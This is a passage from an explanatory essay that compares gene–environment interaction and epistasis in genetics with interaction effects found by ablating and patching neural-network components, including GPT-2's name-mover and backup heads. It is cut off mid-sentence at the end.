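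relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂²/h₁²) × L

where ρ is the correlation between causal effects in the two populations, h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities due to common variants, and L combines the differences in linkage and allele frequency. If effects and heritabilities are the same in both populations, only L remains. The researchers compared this prediction with the accuracy of scores built from people of European ancestry. The table gives averages over traits, and the last column includes only traits for which accuracy clearly fell.

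| Ancestry of the people tested | Observed accuracy, relative to Europeans | Accuracy predicted from linkage and frequency alone | Share of the loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 28% | 36% | 83% |
| East Asian | 31% | 79% | 34% |
| South Asian | 54% | 87% | 25% |

For African ancestry, where the loss is greatest, this agrees with the evidence that effects are similar. But the formula is approximate. For some cholesterol measures it predicted a larger loss than occurred, so linkage and frequency appeared to explain more than 100 per cent of the loss. The analysis also covers only variants with a frequency above 1 per cent in each ancestry.

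Linkage and frequency explain much less of the loss in Asian populations, and the studies of African and European segments cannot show whether effects differ there. The correlation of 0.85 that Hou and colleagues report between Japanese and British data would not fully account for the East Asian figure. Squaring it and multiplying by 79 per cent gives a predicted accuracy of 57 per cent, well above the observed 31 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different traits, but it suggests that differences in heritability or errors in the formula also contribute. Environmental differences could contribute by changing either heritability or the effects themselves.

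Portability also varies between traits. In *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy in the UK Biobank changed with people's genetic distance from those used to build the scores. For several traits related to immunity, accuracy fell almost to zero at only intermediate distances. They suggest that the associations behind these scores may be more specific to one ancestry than those for other traits. White blood cells are part of the immune system, so the possible exception in Hu and colleagues' data may belong to the same pattern. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that genetic distance predicted a score's accuracy poorly for individuals.

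## Whether a gene's effect holds in another environment

Populations differ in diet, climate and medical care as well as in their genomes, so an allele could have different effects in two populations even if genetic background made no difference. With plants, flies and mice, researchers can test this by raising the same genotype in several environments. The result is the genotype's norm of reaction, a curve or table showing its trait in each environment.

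### Parallel, fanning and crossing lines

Suppose a grower plants two genotypes, G1 and G2, in dry, moderate and wet soil. G1 always grows to the heights in the first row. The other rows give three possible norms of reaction for G2.

| Height in cm | Dry | Moderate | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| G2, parallel to G1 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| G2, fanning out from G1 | 44 | 55 | 66 |
| G2, crossing G1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

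In the parallel case, G2 is 5 cm taller in every soil, so the effects of genotype and environment add. In the fanning case, G2 is taller by 4, 5 or 6 cm depending on the soil, but this is 10 per cent each time, so the two lines become parallel on a logarithmic scale. In the crossing case, G2 is 10 cm taller in dry soil and 10 cm shorter in wet soil. No increasing transformation can remove a crossing, just as none can remove sign epistasis.

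Lines that fan out and lines that cross both show gene–environment interaction. If the lines fan out, G2 is taller in every soil and only the size of its advantage varies, but if they cross, a grower has to know the soil to tell which variety is taller.

### Lewontin's argument against variance shares

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin thought geneticists should study norms of reaction instead of dividing a trait's variance into genetic and environmental parts, as they had been doing. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006, he argued that this division cannot show how genes and environments cause the trait. One of his targets was the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had inferred from the high heritability of IQ scores that environmental differences could not account for the gap in average scores between black and white Americans.

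Lewontin began with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, an observer can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Genes and environments work together like the mixer and the bricklayer, so nobody can say how many inches of a person's height come from each. Geneticists therefore ask how much of the variation in a population is associated with each. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genotypes and environments are common in that population.

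The crossing genotypes illustrate this. Each population in the next table has equal numbers of G1 and G2, spread in the same way over the three soils.

| Plants in dry, moderate and wet soil | Taller on average | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Interaction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | Neither | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | G1 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 24.75 |
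| 90%, 10%, 0% | G2 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 24.75 |

Each genotype responds to water in the same way in all three populations, but the genetic share of the variance is zero in the first and 82 per cent in each of the other two. Interaction makes up only 9 per cent of the variance in those two, so an investigator who studied just one of them could easily conclude that the two genotypes' response lines were nearly parallel.

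Lewontin also criticized the idea that genetic variance is the amount that would remain if everyone had the same environment. The total variance in the first population is 10. If the grower waters all the soil until it is wet, the G1 plants reach 60 cm and the G2 plants 50 cm, so removing the environmental variation raises the total variance to 25. Removing the genetic variation can also increase it, since a population of G1 plants alone would have a variance of 20.

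Heritability therefore does not predict what an intervention will achieve. Even a trait with a heritability of 1 may change completely in a new environment. Lewontin pointed out that inborn errors of metabolism would otherwise be incurable.

Lewontin allowed one exception, when the lines are parallel. Two genotypes then differ by the same amount in every environment, so it doesn't matter which environments the investigator sampled. But he thought geneticists assumed parallel lines far too readily. Like Hansen after him, he rejected the comparison with a Taylor series, which holds only near its starting point. He advised geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

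### Local answers and crossing lines

Defenders of variance analysis reply that an estimate specific to one population and range of environments is appropriate for questions about those conditions. A breeder who will keep planting similar varieties in similar fields wants to know how much of the variation there is genetic, and has no use for an average over soils no one will farm. Lewontin accepted that a finer analysis, which separates out the additive part of the genetic variance, can predict the response to selection, but he thought human geneticists had more urgent problems.

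The philosopher Neven Sesardic adds that critics have to show that norms of reaction cross, not just assume it. Lewontin's diagrams prove that crossing lines would mislead an investigator, but they are not evidence that the lines for human traits cross in the range of environments where people live. Lewontin conceded that such evidence was hard to find, and impossible to obtain for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. In his animal example, the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, many of the lines did cross. However, those flies carried two identical copies of a whole chromosome, which is unusual in nature and may have exaggerated the differences.

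Sesardic's demand is fair, but it applies to both sides. Anyone who argues from high heritability that a new kind of schooling or medicine would make little difference assumes that the norms of reaction stay flat in an environment nobody has tried.

Even when the lines are parallel, so that a gene has the same effect in every environment, a share of variance can be a poor guide to action. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farm where plants grow 30 units taller with each step up in fertilizer quality and 5 units taller with each step up in breed, whatever the combination. If the farmer uses three fertilizers and three breeds in equal proportions, fertilizer accounts for 36 times as much variation as breed. The farmer can afford either to plant only the best breed or to raise the share of the best fertilizer from a third to 40 per cent, reducing the other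 two equally. Planting only the best breed would add 5 units to the average height, and changing the fertilizer mix would add only 3. The effects per step stay the same under any new plan, but the shares of variance depend on the proportions of each fertilizer and breed.

Northcott also points out a limit to Lewontin's own remedy, the norm of reaction. A norm of reaction for temperature holds only while other conditions, such as acidity and oxygen, stay the same, so it is still local, though less so than a share of variance.

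Another philosopher, James Tabery, attributes the dispute's persistence to a difference between two kinds of research. Some investigators measure how far differences in genes and environments account for differences between individuals, and they treat an interaction as the variance left over after the separate contributions of genes and environments are added. Others try to explain the mechanisms through which genes and environments jointly produce a trait, and they treat an interaction as a way in which causes depend on one another during development. The debate over gene interaction divides along much the same line. Lewontin's argument succeeds against anyone who offers a share of variance as an account of a mechanism, but it doesn't establish how often real norms of reaction are far from parallel.

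### The same mice in three laboratories

Researchers can use inbred mice to test whether a gene's effect holds in another environment, because animals of the same sex and strain have virtually the same genome. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek treated the laboratory as the environment and tested the same eight genotypes, mostly inbred strains, in Portland, Edmonton and Albany.

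They tried to remove every difference between the sites. Crabbe (2004) recalls in *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior* that they used the same bedding, lighting schedule, apparatus and test procedures, and set up their breeding pairs on the same day. They then tested 379 mice on six behaviours, including movement in an open arena, anxiety in a raised maze, activity after a cocaine injection and preference for alcohol over water.

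Genotype was by far the most important influence on every behaviour except time spent in the open arms of the maze. In the alcohol test, the strains differed in almost the same way in all three laboratories. The laboratory was the next most important influence, and mice seemed less anxious in Edmonton, for example. In several tests, the differences between strains also depended on the laboratory, so the norms of reaction were not parallel. Some strains responded unusually to cocaine in Edmonton, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

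The person handling the mice may affect the result. Crabbe describes another laboratory's records of how quickly 8,034 mice of 40 genotypes pulled their tails out of hot water. Twelve experimenters had run the tests, and knowing which of them had tested a mouse predicted its result slightly better than knowing its genotype. A new experiment with 192 mice confirmed that the experimenter, the genotype and the time of day all mattered.

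The interactions were real but usually smaller than the differences between strains. Mackay and Anholt (2007) report that in a later study by Wahlsten's group, interaction effects averaged 17 per cent of the main effects for movement and 18 per cent for alcohol preference. Some strain differences have lasted for decades. When Crabbe compared results from 2002 with older ones, the squared correlation for movement in an open arena was 0.90 even with a study from 1953. For anxiety in the raised maze, it was only 0.37 with a study from 1993, because three of the seven strains tested in both studies behaved very differently.

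Stricter standardisation would make results easier to repeat but not more general. Crabbe warns that if every laboratory used the same conditions, researchers might miss a mutation whose effect appears only under other conditions, or spend years studying an effect that exists only under the standard ones.

### A gene for responding to stress

The most famous claim of gene–environment interaction in people concerned depression. The serotonin transporter gene helps brain cells reabsorb serotonin, and a stretch of DNA that controls its activity comes in a short and a long form. In 2003, researchers who had followed a group of New Zealanders since early childhood reported that stressful events, such as losing a job or a home, were more likely to lead to depression in people with at least one copy of the short form. Genotype alone had no clear association with depression, so on this account the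 norms of reaction diverged as stress increased.

The idea was plausible, and experiments on mice, monkeys and human brain activity supported it. It could also explain why earlier searches for depression genes had given inconsistent results, since a gene that matters only under stress would be easy to miss. But the evidence was thin. Among the people in the 847-person analysis who had experienced at least four stressful events, 33 per cent of those with a short allele became depressed, compared with 17 per cent of those with two long alleles. The second group had only 29 people, so the 17 per cent represents about five of them.

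Thousands of papers cited the finding, and many researchers looked for similar interactions with other "candidate" genes, chosen for their presumed function. The published results appear strongly biased towards positive findings. Among 103 studies of candidate gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009, 96 per cent of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27 per cent of replication attempts were. The median sample was 345 people, while detecting the strongest single variant found in a later genome-wide study of depression would take about 34,000.

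In 2019, another group published a preregistered test of the best-known candidate genes, with samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. They took the most studied variant in each of 16 genes and tested it 32 times for interaction with trauma, deprivation and other stresses, using several definitions of depression. None of the 512 tests met even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two thirds, but the serotonin transporter variant hardly altered that effect.

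Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. The researchers tested this by simulation. They found that even if a coin toss had decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have detected interactions as large as those small studies could reliably find. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, likewise attribute the largely spurious results of candidate-gene studies to small samples.

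The failure is strong evidence against large interactions involving these variants. Genetic effects on depression could still vary with stress, because a search of 16 genes could have missed many small interactions elsewhere in the genome.

### Yeast in fourteen conditions

Yeast researchers can test whether an interaction between two genes persists in a different environment. Most large screens had used a single growth condition, so nobody knew what fraction of interactions occurred only in other conditions, as Jaffe, Dziulko and colleagues (2019) noted in *Improved discovery of genetic interactions using CRISPRiSeq across multiple environments*.

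Costanzo, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental robustness of the global yeast genetic interaction network*, tested 30,000 representative gene pairs in 14 conditions. Most of the interactions stayed the same, and the new ones often linked genes with only distantly related functions. The effects of single genes depended more on the environment. According to a summary in *Science*, mutations in up to 24 per cent of yeast genes affected fitness in at least one of the conditions.

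The pattern that Costanzo and colleagues found may hold for the conditions they tried but not for yeast that survives starvation without growing. *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* describes yeast that either grew with limited nutrients or had stopped dividing for lack of them. Neither the fitness of the mutants nor their patterns of interaction correlated significantly with the results of the 2016 screen, in which the yeast grew on a nutrient-rich medium. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, because the 2016 screen measured colony size and this study used other measurements. Random error is a less likely explanation, since the agreement was poor even for interactions that were significant in both studies.

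### Three kinds of change in human genetic effects

Researchers can now use large databases to look for gene–environment interaction across the whole human genome by comparing the estimated effects of alleles between groups, such as smokers and non-smokers. In their assessment of *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics*, by Weine, Smith and colleagues, the editors note that such interactions are well known in model organisms but hard to detect in human data.

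Durvasula and Price (2025), in *Distinct explanations underlie gene-environment interactions in the UK Biobank*, separate three ways in which an environment might alter genetic effects. One can write their model as

y = Σ gᵢ(βᵢ + γᵢE + sβᵢE) + (1 + tE)ε

where gᵢ is the number of copies of variant i, βᵢ is its effect when E is zero, E is the environmental variable and ε covers all other influences. The γ terms change the effects of particular variants, s stretches all the genetic effects by the same factor, and t stretches everything else. Here is what each would do to a trait with two variants:

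| | Effects of the two variants | Standard deviation of other influences |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | 2 and 1 | 4 |
| Second environment, if particular effects change | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Second environment, if all genetic effects grow | 3 and 1.5 | 4 |
| Second environment, if everything grows | 3 and 1.5 | 6 |

If particular genes' effects change between two environments, the correlation between genetic effects in the two falls below 1. If all the genetic effects grow by the same factor in the second environment but environmental effects don't, the correlation stays at 1, but a polygenic score has a larger effect there and heritability rises. If genetic and environmental effects all grow by the same factor, the score again has a larger effect but heritability doesn't change. *Gene-environment interactions*, an essay on the blog The Infinitesimal, suggests that an environment that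 acts close to one gene will change that gene's effect, while one that alters a broad process such as metabolism will amplify genetic and environmental influences together.

Durvasula and Price tested 33 traits and diseases against ten aspects of people's lives, including diet, smoking and time spent watching television. Of the 330 combinations, 19 showed changes in the effects of particular variants, 28 showed an increase in all genetic effects, and 15 showed an increase in both genetic and non-genetic effects. An earlier version, Durvasula and Price (2023), reported that genetic effects in different environments had an average correlation of 0.95 across the 19 combinations. The correlation between genetic effects on white blood cell count in smokers and non-smokers was also 0.95, so most variants affect the count in much the same way in both groups.

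The earlier version also estimated the average share of trait variance that the interactions explained. This was 0.27 per cent for changes in particular effects, 2.6 per cent for growth in all genetic effects and 0.13 per cent for growth in everything, compared with 29 per cent for the additive effects of common variants. The 2.6 per cent is the least secure figure because it came disproportionately from diseases, for which the choice of scale complicates the results, according to the published paper. On the other hand, the ten variables, some poorly measured, cover only a small part of what differs between people's lives.

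Sex made more difference than any of the ten. For 22 of the 33 traits, the correlation between genetic effects in men and women was clearly below 1, with an average of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.66 for waist-to-hip ratio adjusted for body mass index.

A multiplicative scale would also make every effect grow. Costantino and colleagues found very strong evidence that a polygenic score for height has a larger effect in men than in women (P = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). An allele that makes people 1 per cent taller adds more centimetres to a man because men are taller on average. The plants whose norms of reaction fanned out show the same pattern. When the researchers took the logarithm of height, the interaction was no longer significant. They found 188 interactions between sex and polygenic scores across 32 traits. Taking logarithms removed 23 per cent of them, and 46 per cent disappeared under at least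 one of the power transformations they tried.

The interactions for testosterone remained significant on nearly every scale, as expected for a hormone that the two sexes produce and regulate differently. Changes in particular effects are generally harder to explain by the choice of scale. A smooth transformation multiplies all small effects in an environment by roughly the same factor, so it should leave the correlation of effects between environments close to 1. The 19 combinations in which particular effects changed are therefore better evidence of interaction than the 15 in which all effects grew.

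*A cross-population compendium of gene-environment interactions* (2026) analysed 440,210 people from European and Japanese populations and tried to replicate the results in 539,794 others. It reports that gene interactions with age, sex and lifestyle systematically affected how well polygenic scores predicted traits and how well the scores transferred between populations. Hu and colleagues had concluded that interactions were not a major reason for poor transfer within the United Kingdom. Both findings could be right, because people of different ancestry in one country may live in more similar conditions than people in Europe and Japan do.

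The compendium also traced one apparent interaction with diet to reverse causation, in which a disease had led people to change what they ate. Suppose people with high blood sugar fall ill and then give up sweets. An allele that raises blood sugar may seem to have different effects in people who eat sweets and people who don't, even though diet has not changed what the allele does, because blood sugar itself has affected who eats sweets.

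## Ablation and patching in neural networks: when component effects do not add

A geneticist who finds an interaction in human data has to ask whether an unmeasured variant or reverse causation produced it. Researchers who study neural networks largely avoid these problems because they can change any component of a trained network and rerun the network on the same input. Even so, the effects of changing components separately often don't sum to the effect of changing them together. Some components matter only while others are working, and some matter only after others are removed.

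### From genes to components

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Locus | Component, such as an attention head |
| Allele | The component's activation on a particular input |
| Knockout | Ablation |
| Replacing one allele with another | Activation patching |
| Genetic background | The states of all the other components |
| Environment | The prompt or other input |
| Trait | A chosen measure of the output |

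In an early experiment, a component's effect depended on both the input and which other components were present. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then removed its units singly and in pairs. Removing a pair reduced accuracy by more than the two separate reductions combined. Removing one particular unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

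Networks are much easier to experiment on than organisms because a researcher can produce any combination of changes, and a network with fixed settings gives essentially the same output every time. The number of combinations is still a problem, since 26 components, each intact or ablated, can be combined in about 67 million ways.

The comparison with genetics is weakest for the environment, which corresponds to the prompt. Moving a plant to wetter soil leaves its alleles unchanged, but a new prompt changes the activations of nearly every component, so it also changes the background in which each component's effect is measured.

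Ablation and patching can also put a network into states that never occur naturally. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when a statement is true and 4 when it is false. Setting the activation to zero gives the later layers a value that neither kind of statement produces. Setting it to the average, 5, may do the same. Patching uses a value from a real input but combines it with activations from another. Gene deletions can be just as artificial, but the alleles in human studies all come from living people.

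There is also no natural population of ablated networks. Functional epistasis applies directly to networks because it needs only four measurements. Statistical epistasis has a counterpart only once the researcher decides how often to ablate each component. This ablation frequency takes the place of allele frequency.

### Four runs of one network

Many of these experiments use the same task. A language model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Anna and Peter left the office, Peter gave the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". The model gives every candidate for the next word a raw score, called a logit, and researchers subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name is repeated, and others, called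 name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, returned to this circuit with 1,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair repeated a name, and the other put three different names into the same sentence. For each head, they compared four runs. Let y11 be the logit difference when the whole network runs on the repeated-name prompt, and y00 the value when it runs on the three-name prompt. In y10, only the head's activation comes from the repeated-name prompt, and in y01, everything except the head's activation does. Then

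pure effect = y10 − y00

interaction = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

usual patching effect = y11 − y01 = pure effect + interaction

The interaction has the same formula as functional epistasis, with the head as one locus and the rest of the network as the other. Researchers usually start from the normal run and patch in an activation from the altered prompt, so they measure the sum of the pure effect and the interaction. They have often attributed that sum to the head alone.

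The table gives average results for five heads. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Usual patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
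| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by the usual measure. It can perform much of the task alone, yet replacing its activation in the normal run reduces performance only slightly. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect but 142nd by the usual measure, which would make this name mover look harmful.

L5H5 behaves more like an allele in the bacteria that need two enzymes to digest a sugar. Its activation has almost no effect when the other heads are processing three different names, but replacing it in the normal run reduces performance more than replacing L9H9. A ranking by pure effects would therefore miss most of the heads that detect repetition, while the usual ranking places the name movers too low.

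These figures are also averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average, so a head's average effect poorly predicts its effect on any one prompt.

Ablation and patching can disagree for a related reason. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that patching changes the difference between two inputs, while ablating weights removes a component's entire contribution. If several components carry the same information, ablating one may do nothing even though patching it has a large effect. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a substantial gap between the two measures in all five cases it tested.

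### When the effects do add

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured output, which describes its curvature, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is the multidimensional version of f″st in Crow's argument that small genetic effects nearly add. It is zero if either change is zero, or if the later layers respond linearly to the two changes.

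Interactions should therefore be small when the two prompts are similar, and in GPT-2 small they mostly were. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the heads ranked almost identically by pure and usual effects, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the researchers swapped the names, but 0.509 when they used three new ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the three-name prompts was 0.15.

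However, if both prompts contain a repeated name, patching reveals much less about the heads that detect repetition. Head L5H5 comes second with three-name prompts, but the usual ranking would leave it outside the top 26 with swapped names. A researcher can make the effects nearly additive by choosing similar prompts, but may then miss some of the components that the task requires.

Additivity is also common in artificial test cases. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these compiled programs and found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so changes to different variables seldom affect the same calculation. Researchers use these compiled models to test methods for finding circuits,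 so a method may pass without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained language models.

Some behaviour of trained models is also close to additive. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured how intervening on combinations of components in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B changed its tendency to refuse requests. A calibrated additive model predicted the effects of combinations not used to fit it with an R² of 0.983. Calibration can absorb part of an interaction into the components' separate effects, as average effects do in genetics, so the result is stronger evidence that a sum predicts well than that the components do not interact.

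### Ablating groups of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define an interaction between two components that a researcher patches or ablates together. If Y is the output, A and B are the two changes and Y(∅) is the normal output, then

cross-interaction = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

This is functional epistasis with the sign reversed, because damage is positive in the formula. For example, GPT-2 small can complete a range of years with a plausible later year. Ablating one of its early layers of neurons lowered the score on this task by 0.374, ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 0.216, the amount by which the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages.

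The largest effect came from ablating whole groups of heads on the names task by replacing each activation with its value on the three-name prompt.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

If the two groups' effects added, ablating all the heads would reduce the right name's lead over the wrong one by 6.19. Ablating them all reduced it by less than ablating the circuit alone did, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The heads outside the circuit show what a geneticist would call sign epistasis, because they shift the output towards the right name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but towards the wrong one by 1.08 when it is missing.

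This complicates the usual test of a proposed circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives. That test measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is working, so it can't show what they do when the circuit fails.

### Backup heads

In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 small could still complete the names task after they ablated its name movers. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the ablated heads' function. The same year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between the layers of a much larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Researchers now usually call it self-repair. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had several causes.

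In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate. The intact model favoured the right name by 2.57 logits. Without the three name movers it still favoured it by 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounted for part of the repair.

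In the extreme case, a backup does nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network cannot distinguish such a backup from a component that never matters. Their method measures each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. The change equals the sum of all interactions between the head and the removed name movers. With three name movers, one comparison per candidate head replaces seven interaction terms: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way.

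With this method, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve further tests, the growth of a component's effect correlated positively with the repair it carried out, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

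Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. The effect of another, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers ablated the name movers, and L11H2 changed from favouring the wrong name to favouring the right one. Part of the difference from Gong and colleagues' results may arise because Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with values from another prompt, while Gong and colleagues removed them.

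### Switches and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "backup" components respond to the same signal all the time, rather than switching on after damage as the name suggests. In their view, ablation merely changes the signal.

They express any change to a neuron as a dose. For the neuron with an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, 6 is a dose of +1, the midpoint of 5 is a dose of 0, and 4 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5, well outside the natural range. If the two activations were 5.2 and 4.8, setting it to zero would be a dose of −25. A researcher who sets a neuron to zero on many prompts therefore gives each prompt a different dose, usually without knowing it.

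Ahmad and colleagues worked with four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they varied the dose λ of the one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, then measured the contribution E of components in later layers. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. They instead fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

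where "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they supported the right answer more, or opposed it less, as the original signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

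A counterweight still interacts with the neuron, because its contribution depends on the neuron's state, but its steady response can be explained without a dormant mechanism. Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with this explanation, as the backups in GPT-2 were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation. The response follows a straight line only for doses between the two natural values, and levels off at more extreme ones. In the GPT-2 names circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the others may act more like switches.

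Self-repair can include several such responses at once. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide it into three parts:

harm = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads no longer make. R is the gain when heads that normally lower the correct name's score lower it less. B is the net change in the other components' contributions, and N comes from the network's final rescaling of its running total. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression (R) accounted for 0.32 of this and other components (B) for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling (N). Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that rescaling explained less than 5 per cent of the responses they checked.

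Gupta and colleagues then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest and largest gave these results for equal direct damage:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Harm at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smaller model repaired all the damage and slightly more. But components can interact substantially even when there is little net repair. In a similar test of the 12B model, preventing selected heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30, even though the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Large responses in opposite directions may have nearly cancelled.

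*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests the opposite effect of model size. Ablating five heads that help models continue repeated text reduced that ability by amounts ranging from 64 per cent in one model to less than 4 per cent in GPT-2 large. However, five heads may account for a smaller share of the ability in a larger model. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the direct damage, but they studied only one task and a single training run at each size.

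### Networks trained on DNA and cells

Researchers have begun to call these effects epistasis, borrowing the term from genetics. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, measured "pairwise epistasis" in DNABERT-2, a network that learns to fill in missing stretches of DNA. This epistasis is between parts of the network, not between the genes in its training data.

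One study examined ten rows of weights, chosen because they produce unusually large activations. Ablating one of these rows raised the network's prediction error, or loss, by 0.0218, and ablating another raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400, which is 2.0118 more than the sum of the separate increases. The pair resembles two yeast genes where a cell can survive losing either one but not both.

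To see whether this pair was exceptional, they suppressed many combinations of the ten rows and tried to predict the results for 20 combinations left out of the fitting. The table gives R² for those 20.

| Model of the combined effects | Rows at half strength | Rows fully ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted additive effects | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Additive effects and all 45 pairs | 0.888 | 0.790 |

At half strength, adding the separately measured effects gave an R² of −0.023, slightly worse than predicting the average every time. Fitting the additive effects to combinations instead improved the prediction considerably, and including pairwise terms removed most of the remaining error. The pairwise terms also reduced the average error in all 100 alternative splits of the data. The pair from the direct experiment had the largest interaction term.

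This is strong evidence of interaction among these ten rows, but weaker evidence of interaction in the rest of DNABERT-2, because the researchers selected the rows for their extreme activations. The R² values also depend on which combinations they tested, just as the additive share of genetic variance depends on allele frequencies.

Geneformer, a network trained on the activity of genes in single cells, shows the opposite pattern. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in an early layer and measured the effect on features in a later one. Ablating two features together had about 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three had about 59 per cent. Of 5,000 three-way effects, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

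Kendiukhov attributes this to redundancy. Seven of the eight groups of three came from a single biological process, so some overlap was likely, but the group that mixed two processes gave a similar result. The study also measured changes inside the network, which may not affect its predictions.

Redundancy could also explain why ablating seemingly important attention heads in Geneformer has little effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads by how well their attention patterns matched known relationships between genes. Ablating the top 50 did not significantly reduce performance, but ablating randomly chosen heads did. Either other components can replace the top-ranked heads or the network does not use those heads for this task, and the ablation alone cannot show which.

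### Logits, probabilities and loss

As in genetics, the size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula, H̄ is the curvature of whatever output the researcher chooses to record. Recording a probability instead of a logit adds another curve. If only two words are possible and d is the logit of the right word minus that of the wrong one, the right word has the probability

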